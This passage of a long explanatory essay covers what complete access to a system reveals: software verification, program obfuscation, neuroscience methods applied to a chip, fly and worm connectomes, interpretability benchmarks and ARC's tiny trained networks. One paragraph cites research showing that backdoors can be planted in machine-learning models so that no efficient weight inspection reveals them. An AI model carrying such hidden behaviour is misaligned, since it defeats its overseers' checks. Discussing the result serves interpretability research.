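The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware works and that the compiler, start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly are correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code for one type of chip, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof doesn't cover how long operations take, so an attacker might still learn secrets by timing them. The kernel may also do something nobody intended if the specification allows it.

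AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

These proofs establish narrower properties than the seL4 proof does. For example, one result is that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they run in a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and their input is no larger than a set size. This doesn't show that the library gives correct answers.

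A size limit can be less of a drawback than it sounds, though. A Heartbleed attack needs a request of only a few bytes, so a proof covering all short messages could have ruled it out. The proof would have to count every read beyond the message as an error, including reads that don't crash the program.

### What code has and weights lack

Code comes with many clues to what its authors intended. Programmers name variables and functions, divide large programs into modules with separate jobs, and add comments for their colleagues. A version history often records who changed a line, when and why. These clues can mislead, but even a misleading name gives a reader a guess to test. In OpenSSL's heartbeat code, for example, the variable called "payload" held the claimed length of the text rather than the text itself.

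A trained network's weights have no such labels. Its developer may have kept the training data and copies of the weights from different stages of training. These records can help show how a weight became 0.37, but they can't contain a reason for choosing that value, because nobody chose it. The IRS once employed people who had a theory, in Naur's sense, of the Master File, and some of them could still answer questions about it, but nobody has ever had such a theory of a trained network.

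However, weights have two advantages over code. One is that they have gradients. A gradient lists the rate at which the output would change if each number in the network rose slightly. On the inputs 3 and 5, the distance network's output is 2. Raising the first input by 0.01 lowers the output to 1.99, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it to 2.01, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is (−1, 1). For a large network, one calculation gives these rates for all the weights at once, and it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Most code has nothing similar, because changing one character of an assembly instruction gives a different instruction or an error, not a slightly different result.

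The other advantage is that experiments are exact and easy to run. Someone with complete access can set a single activation to zero, leave everything else alone and run the network again. Doing this to the second neuron of the distance network changes the output for 3 and 5 from 2 to 0, but the output for 5 and 3 is still 2. So the second neuron matters only when the second input is larger. A computer can repeat such experiments millions of times without damaging the network. Programmers can experiment on code too, but a program with one part disabled often crashes. The Master File also exchanges data with hundreds of other applications, so a realistic experiment needs test versions of many of them.

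Neither advantage helps much with behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger. For example, the distance network's third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 1000), outputs 0 on the inputs 3 and 5, and still does if any of its numbers changes slightly. Its share of the gradient is therefore zero, and switching it off does not change the network's output for these inputs.

### Programs written to be unreadable

Programmers can also make code hard to understand on purpose, using tools called obfuscators. These replace names with meaningless ones, delete comments and scramble the order of the steps without changing what the program does. Companies use them to protect trade secrets, and criminals use them to hide malware. Obfuscation slows readers down, but usually nobody can say by how much. Cryptographers wanted to know whether an obfuscator could provably hide everything about how a program works.

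In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues gave an exact definition. Let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. It must behave just as P does and run at a similar speed. The obfuscator is a *virtual black box* if, for every efficient program A that reads O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about it, there is an efficient program S that does about as well with only black-box access to P:

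$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P)) = \text{yes}] - \Pr[S^{P} = \text{yes}]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's length, and "negligible" means smaller than one divided by any fixed power of that length, once programs are long enough. With such an obfuscator, complete access to a program would be no more useful than black-box access.

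Cryptographers can write some programs so that someone who reads the code learns little about the secrets in it. For example, a login program can store a scrambled version of the password that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. It then scrambles whatever the user types and compares the two. Reading the program helps an attacker very little, except by letting them test guesses quickly.

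Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. The core of their proof uses two secret strings, a and b, each consisting of, say, 100 random bits, and three programs:

- C prints b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- Z prints 0 whatever its input.
- D takes the text of another program, runs it on a for a limited time, and prints 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

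Suppose someone has D and a second program, which is either C or Z, and wants to know which. If they have the text of both programs, they can run D on the second program's text, and D will output 1 for C and 0 for Z. This works however well an obfuscator has disguised the texts, because the obfuscator can't change what the programs do.

With only black-box access, they can't do this, because they have no text to give to D. They could try inputs on the second program, but C and Z behave differently only on a, and each guess has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being a. They could also write programs and give those to D, but D prints 1 only for a program that gives b when run on a, and such a program is just as hard to guess. Having the text therefore makes it easy to answer a yes-or-no question that is practically impossible to answer with black-box access alone. The full proof combines the two programs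 into one, which requires more care.

The theorem shows that a program's text, however scrambled, can sometimes reveal more than any number of test runs. But this relies on a program designed for the purpose, and the text can be used without being understood. The theorem therefore gives little reason to hope that someone could read an ordinary program scrambled by a good obfuscator.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

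In the same paper, Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, the *indistinguishability obfuscator*. Given two programs of the same length that always produce the same output for the same input, it creates obfuscated versions that no efficient method can tell apart. For example, one program might compute x + x and the other 2x, with the shorter one padded. A reader of an obfuscated version may still learn a lot about what the program computes, but can't find out which of the two was the original.

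With unlimited time, this would be easy. We could replace every program with the alphabetically first program that has the same length and behaviour, so both versions would become the same text. It is difficult to get the same protection efficiently.

The definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret will stay hidden, but an indistinguishability obfuscator hides as much as any equivalent program of similar size could. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) showed this in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* with the following argument. Suppose a program P can be rewritten as an equivalent program P′ that hides a certain secret. If we pad P to the length of P′, the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. Anyone who has P′ could produce its obfuscated version, so that version can't reveal the secret, and neither can the obfuscated version of P.

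For years, nobody knew how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator without relying on new and doubtful assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) gave a construction that is secure if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers had long believed. The result is theoretical, and constructions of this kind have been far too slow for everyday software.

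Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can have behaviour that no efficient inspection of its weights reveals. As with the halting problem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but it doesn't settle how hard it is to understand a network that nobody designed to hide anything.

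## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Researchers can't check an explanation of a trained network or a brain against a designer's plans, because no such plans exist. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip, which engineers understand completely. Good methods should have led them to the explanation that engineering students learn.

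The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. An earlier project had removed its casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and used the images to map the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches turned on or off by electrical signals. A program can use this wiring diagram to simulate the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

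The researchers had complete access to a fully specified system and could reproduce its behaviour. They wanted to know whether their methods could also explain it, and they already knew the correct explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The result goes to a register or back to memory, and the chip fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

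### What the methods found

To learn what a part of the brain does, neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing it. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 only one. (The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

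Transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might still conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 out of the last binary digit. Adding 1 to an odd number needs that carry (0111 + 1 = 1000), but adding 1 to an even number doesn't (0110 + 1 = 0111). If two of the three games add 1 only to even numbers while they start up, and the third also adds 1 to an odd number, damage to this transistor stops only the third game. The experiment would correctly show that this game needs the transistor, but not that the transistor is part of an adder.

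Neuroscientists also measure a neuron's tuning, meaning how its firing rate depends on what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as one firing, and compared its firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons do. None of the five transistors they present has a direct role in setting the brightness. The apparent tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's computations change between stages of a game.

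Other methods look at many components together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs switched almost independently, yet the group was far more coordinated than independent switches would be. Averaging the activity over small regions of the chip, as a brain scan does, revealed rhythms that differed between regions. Neuroscientists have attached much significance to both patterns in real brains, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation.

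Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another region's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

Two analyses came closer to the chip's real organisation. One sorted the transistors around the registers into types according to their connections, and several types matched real roles, such as storing a bit. The other, a form of dimension reduction, described the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of six patterns over time. Jonas and Kording compared the patterns with 25 signals of known purpose. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for whether the chip was reading from memory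 or writing to it. These facts are true and important, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers. None of the methods searched for functions built out of smaller functions, which is how engineers explain the chip.

### Was the test fair?

Critics can object that a video game is a poor behaviour to study because it uses so many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. For example, a transistor that matters when the chip adds but not when it copies is probably part of the adder. They used whole games because brain researchers can rarely get an animal to perform a single computation. The neuroscientist John Krakauer told the podcaster Rutt that researchers should work out the component parts of a behaviour before looking for its neural circuits. *Neuroscience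 Needs Behavior* similarly uses the chip study to question whether examining the hardware is the best way to find the processes behind a behaviour.

Jonas and Kording also think that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches in use at the time. They had used classic methods that students learn, and they hoped for new ones that search for hierarchy or compare several processors. They add that the most obvious help would have been a better theory, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

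Jonas and Kording are less willing to accept the objection that a chip is not a brain. According to a comment on Slashdot, the machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux called the 6502 about as different from a brain as it could be. Jonas and Kording grant that the differences are large and that people should be cautious about generalising. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has no random noise, and researchers can run any experiment on it. A method might still work on brains and fail on chips, for instance if brain regions are more specialised than transistors, so the study doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains. It does show that they can produce familiar and convincing results without leading to an explanation.

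### The worm's wiring diagram

The wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but such a map, called a connectome, leaves out most of what a simulation needs. It shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they make, but not how strong each connection is or how fast it acts, and it doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

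The distance network's output depends on its weights as well as its wiring. Its two inputs both connect to two neurons, which both connect to the output. With the original weights, the inputs 3 and 5 give their distance, 2. If all six weights are ½ instead, they give their average, 4.

The worm was therefore never a fully specified system, so it is a poor example of people failing to understand something despite complete access. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) notes that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown after decades of research with the connectome.

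In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons, which the wiring diagram alone does not show. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs, or about two thirds of all pairs in the head. They then compared the responses with those of a simulation based on the connectome and common assumptions about the neurons.

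Neuron pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but overall the agreement was poor. The R² score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, was below 0. Choosing the connection strengths and signs that best fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor, so some signals probably travelled outside the wiring. Neurons can release chemicals that drift to other neurons without any direct connection. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of one such signalling network.

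### How much the wiring predicts in the fly

Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly by combining the wiring with other knowledge. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the fly's motion-vision pathways. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They set these numbers by training the model, like an artificial network, to detect motion in videos.

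The researchers used no recordings of neurons to build the model, but its predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Together, 50 trained versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. When the 734 numbers were set at random, the model still got these preferences mostly right, but not the directions of motion that neurons prefer. A model trained on the same task with only rough wiring between cell types also did poorly. Accurate predictions therefore needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

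Even both together don't always settle how the circuit works. Liu (2026) notes in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups among the 50 versions had almost the same average error (5.297 and 5.316), although one type of motion detector preferred opposite directions in the two groups. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran used artificial "teacher" and "student" networks with the same connections but different neuron properties. A student could often learn the teacher's task without reproducing its activity. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, recordings from a small share of the neurons can resolve the ambiguity.

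Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the wiring without any training in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons of a fly, using standard settings from an earlier model, and connected them to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas with obstacles. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%.

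This is strong evidence that the measured wiring contributes to navigation, but the wiring doesn't include the rules that turn neural activity into steps and turns, which Minnick and colleagues wrote themselves. They also tested 15 pathways whose role in the animal is known, and only seven passed in full. For example, the neuron that triggers an escape jump couldn't activate its muscle neuron, because the connectome lacks an electrical connection that the two also have in a real fly. And a smell activated 68% of the cells in a region where it normally activates 5 to 10%.

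Comparisons with shuffled wiring can also mislead. Liu simulated the part of the fly's brain that links smells to rewards and punishments, and found that accuracy was 0.09 higher with one set of real connections than with a shuffled version, even when each wiring had its own best settings. When the settings were restricted to those consistent with measurements from real flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. The model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all when one crucial setting had the value that brain imaging suggests. Real flies can learn, so the model must be wrong somewhere. Some conclusions held in every comparison, such as that separate signals for reward and punishment improve learning. Minnick and colleagues used the same settings for both their wirings, so they didn't show how well a rewired network could navigate with settings of its own.

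### Networks with a known algorithm inside

Complete access to an artificial network includes all the connection strengths and dynamics that are missing for the worm and the fly. Researchers can therefore apply Jonas and Kording's idea directly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out which algorithms trained networks have learned. They build a network around a known algorithm, then test whether a method finds it.

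*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such networks. A program called Tracr translates a short piece of code directly into the weights of a transformer. The code might compute, at every point in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. One part of the network then marks every x, and another averages the marks.

The other way is to train a network until it follows a chosen algorithm internally, using interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c, and we want a certain neuron to hold a + b. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3 the neuron should hold 3, and on 4, 5 and 6 it should hold 9. If we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the neuron's activation with the one from the other run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs after such swaps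 match the algorithm's. The same experiment can test a guess about a network whose algorithm nobody knows.

InterpBench is a collection of networks made in this way, and their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights of Tracr's networks do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) turns InterpBench into a test for AI agents, with 84 networks and 163 labelled components. The agent is told which components matter and has to work out what each one does.

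Such tests are better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones. *MIB* (2025) notes that the tasks are relatively simple because people made the circuits by hand, so a method that finds a ten-line program may still fail on what a large model has learned. The tests also rely on a single right answer, which an ordinary network may not have.

### Can experiments single out one mechanism?

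Two networks can give the same outputs in different ways. If both inputs are 0 or 1, the distance network computes XOR, because the distance is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. So does this network, which in effect counts the ones:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

| Inputs a, b | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the distance network | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
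| Neurons in the counting network | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Output of both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The networks give the same outputs on these four inputs, but reading their neurons on the input 1, 1 tells them apart. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a noisy version of this situation. One network sends signals around in loops and the other passes them along a chain, but at a certain delay both give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of black-box trials at that delay can distinguish them. With recordings from a single internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1.

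Choosing between several explanations of one network is harder. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR with two layers of three neurons, which made the network small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 different ways. They also used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms. In all, 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

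The two XOR networks above suggest how this can happen. We can combine all four neurons into one network that adds the results of the two pairs and counts any total above ½ as a 1. The totals for the four inputs are 0, 2, 2 and 0. If we delete either pair, the answers are still right, so each pair is a perfect circuit with its own algorithm, even though the full network uses both.

Spare capacity of this kind probably accounts for part of the result. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, which leaves less spare capacity, the number fell. None of their networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody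 can search a language model this exhaustively, so it is uncertain how common the problem is there.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each is good enough for prediction and control. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on other inputs. On 3 and 5, the distance network gives 2, while the counting network gives 8 − 2 × 7 = −6. The combined network adds these to get −4, which counts as a 0, so anyone who explained it by the distance pair alone would wrongly predict a 1. One remedy they discuss is requiring an explanation to cover the whole network and justify any part it leaves out. This would reject both one-pair explanations of the combined network.

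He and colleagues ask how few components are enough to carry an answer, a narrower question that can have a definite answer even if a network has many valid explanations. They study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in a text to another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". They replace the outputs of a few heads with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and check whether the model switches to that answer. They count a set of heads as sufficient if this works in more than 90% of cases. GPT-2 small, an early language model, needs three heads. Five models with the same design, trained from different random seeds, need only two each, although all six models are at least 98.9% accurate.

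The number of trials needed to support such a claim depends on how close it is to being false. Suppose swapping a certain set of heads really works with probability p, and the claim is that p is above 0.9. The evidence per trial against the nearest false case, a probability of exactly 0.9, is

$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{0.9} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.1},$$

and any method that wrongly accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time needs at least ln(20)/D trials on average. For p = 0.95 that is about 180 trials, and for p = 0.91 about 5,200. When the gap shrinks to a fifth, the cost rises almost thirtyfold. He and colleagues proved a general version of this rule and showed that a well-chosen experiment can approach the minimum.

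They then tried it on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, first predicting how many trials each claim would take. They established 220 of 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size is sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. The number of trials was within the predicted range for 89% of them. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes far more work, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials.

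He and colleagues call these results certificates, but they are statistical, allow a small chance of error, and apply only to prompts drawn from a chosen collection, so they aren't proofs. Still, they establish facts about the inside of a model that nobody could get from its answers alone. A claim that some set of three heads is sufficient remains true even if many other sets of three are sufficient too, so it avoids the problem of competing explanations. But it doesn't explain what the heads compute, just as knowing which transistors Donkey Kong needs doesn't explain how the chip adds.

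## Trained networks with 10 to 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has trained networks so small that a person can read all their weights in a few minutes. They serve as test cases for understanding a network completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, describes a collection of these networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, which in the networks below are all weights). The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put a lot of work into understanding one with 432, but failed.

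The networks they have studied longest read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 5, 1, 2, the answer is the first position. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. At each step, every neuron combines the new number with the previous activations of all the neurons, so the activations work as a memory. After the last number, the network scores every position and outputs the one with the highest score. With d neurons and n numbers, there are d weights for the input, d² for the memory and dn for the scores. A network with two neurons and two numbers therefore has 10 weights, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with sixteen neurons and ten numbers has 432.

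### A two-number network that is always right

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that finds it. Call its neurons a and b. Both start at 0, and when the network reads a number x, they become

$$a_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(-a + b + x), \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(a - b - x).$$

The first position's score is a − b, and the second position's is b − a.

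| | Input 2, 1 | Input 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first number | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| After the second number | a = ReLU(−2 + 1) = 0, b = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | a = ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1, b = ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 |
| Scores | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Answer | second position | first position |

Both answers are right, and the algebra shows that the network never fails. After the first number, a − b equals x₁, whether x₁ is positive or negative. At the second step the neurons therefore become ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same pair as in the distance network. This network subtracts them instead of adding them. Since b − a equals x₁ − x₂, the network outputs the second position exactly when the first number is larger.

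### Reading an error rate off ten weights

The trained version has the same layout but different weights. It gets about one list in 13,000 wrong when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. ARC worked out this rate from the weights.

The first step is to rescale each neuron so that its input weight is 1 or −1. This changes nothing, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so we can multiply everything that enters a neuron by c and divide everything that leaves it by c. Now suppose the first number is positive. After the second number, the neurons are

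$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - p\,x_1), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(q\,x_1 - x_2),$$

and the second position's score minus the first's is Δ = Bb − Aa. Here p, q, A and B are positive numbers that come from the weights, p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. (In the hand-built network, p and q are both exactly 1.) The network should make Δ positive when x₁ is larger and negative when x₂ is larger.

If x₂ is below p·x₁, only b is active, so Δ is positive, which is right. If x₂ is above q·x₁, only a is active, so Δ is negative, which is right too. In between, both neurons are active and

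$$\Delta = (Ap + Bq)\,x_1 - (A + B)\,x_2.$$

The network would always be right in this case if the two coefficients were equal. In the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so it can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. A negative first number gives the same three cases, with two other memory weights in place of p and q.

To turn this into an error rate, picture every list as a point, with x₁ measured across and x₂ up. The correct dividing line is the diagonal, and the network's own dividing line has a slope that differs by 1/2,048. For lines at about 45 degrees, that is an angle of 1/4,096 of a radian. The lists that the network gets wrong lie in two slivers of this width, one on each side of the origin. The normal distribution favours no direction, so the share of lists in the slivers is their total angle divided by a full circle:

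$$\frac{1/2{,}048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation is a mechanistic estimate, deduced from the weights without any sample runs. Estimating the error rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs, because that precision requires observing around 100 errors.

A mechanistic estimate can also be bad. If a network chooses among ten positions, someone might estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore judges these estimates in two ways. It compares their error with that of sampling for the same amount of computing, and conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. It also uses surprise accounting, a test of full understanding.

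### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from June 2024, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. Something that had probability p of happening carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct call of one coin toss carries 1 bit and ten correct calls in a row carry 10. The rule is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

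The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves feed into a final gate, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
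|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE in three cases out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the positions of the NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, because one half always computes the opposite of the other, and "this or its opposite" is always true. The explanation in the second row isn't a proof, but it removes more than half of the surprise by taking one gate into account.

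By ARC's standard, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. The standard allows some surprise because training is a search, and a search can produce coincidences. If the search was thorough enough to find something with a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance, a complete explanation may contain up to 40 bits of surprise.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether the magnitude of each of the four memory weights is above or below 1. Comparing the two coefficients in the four cases where only one neuron is active adds 4 bits. In each of the two cases where both neurons are active, the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per case and brings the total to about 40. Training probably had to make the coefficients in those two cases nearly equal, so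 ARC considers it plausible that the optimization also amounted to about 40 bits.

The comparison is rougher than it looks, because ARC can count the surprise but can only guess at the optimization. The count also depends on how one writes the explanation. One could argue for 36 bits, since the four single-neuron comparisons follow from the checks on the memory weights. With only b active, for instance, the coefficients are Bq and B, and q is at least 1. Still, either count is small, and nothing about this network seems to be left unexplained.

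### From 10 weights to 32

This analysis checked each case separately, which was possible because there were only six. In a deeper network, any neuron can be active or inactive at every step, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking them all would take more computing than sampling. It would also soon add more bits of surprise than the weights take up, and no explanation that long can pass the test.

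The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thought it was already too deep to explain purely case by case, so the researchers looked for approximate symmetries among the weights, which reduce the number of separate checks. They produced two estimates of its accuracy, one requiring less computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than they are for the smaller one. They learned enough to build a network by hand with an accuracy of 99.99%.

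### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Running it takes about 2,900 multiplications, but a simple program can find the second-largest number with fewer than twenty comparisons. The program's answer therefore predicts the network's on 95.3% of lists, and the network's answers are hard to predict only on the other 4.7%.

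ARC managed to work out what neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 do. After rescaling and rounding, their weights give these rules, in which everything on the right is a value from the previous step except the new number x:

$$\begin{aligned}
n_2 &\leftarrow n_2 + n_4 \\
n_4 &\leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4) \\
n_6 &\leftarrow \text{ReLU}(n_2 - x) \\
n_7 &\leftarrow \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x) \\
n_1 &\leftarrow \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x)
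\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the list begins 3, 5, 1, 2:

| After reading | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Neuron 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds any amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far (or 0 if every number was negative). Neuron 7 holds the gap between the latest number and the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before it.

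After the 2, neuron 7 has the value 3, so the largest number is 2 + 3 = 5. Neuron 1, which leaves out the 5, has the value 1, so the largest of the others is 2 + 1 = 3. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number in the list. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons. The network computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is right 99% of the time.

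But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the eleven undecoded neurons have many strong connections, so small groups of them are hard to isolate. The rules above also use rounded weights, and the rounding matters more for neurons that depend on several others. For these reasons, the researchers couldn't use what they knew to accurately estimate how often the whole network is right.

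A thousand runs of this network take about 3 million multiplications and typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that used as much computing would need to be at least that close to be competitive.

### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC published this as a challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does for the same amount of computing. The accuracy is already known to be 95.3%, so one good estimate isn't enough to show that a method works. ARC suggests making many copies of the network, adding enough random noise to their weights to change the accuracy a good deal, and measuring the method's average error across the copies. It would regard success as a major breakthrough.

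Some readers took up the challenge in the post's comments. Keane found that disabling almost any neuron badly hurts the network's performance. The activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle along the spiral encodes a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after.

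Keane also set every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that interference from the eight smaller numbers causes its mistakes. Keane's later analysis tracks only the two largest numbers, and treats the network as a different linear calculation for each pair of positions they can occupy. It goes well beyond the five decoded neurons, but because it leaves out the other eight numbers, it can't be used to work out how often they disturb the network, which the challenge requires. Keane said he was getting close to an explanation but wasn't sure he had followed the brief.

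The challenge apparently remained open in the summer. In his 31 August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) called estimates that match sampling a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding, and said this target can be "surprisingly difficult" to reach.

A solution for one network might not carry over to others trained on the same task. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer consisted of two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. A general method would have to work from whatever weights it is given, without someone first studying each network by hand. ARC is looking for such a method and regards decoding individual neurons mainly as a warm-up.

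### Turning an explanation into a proof

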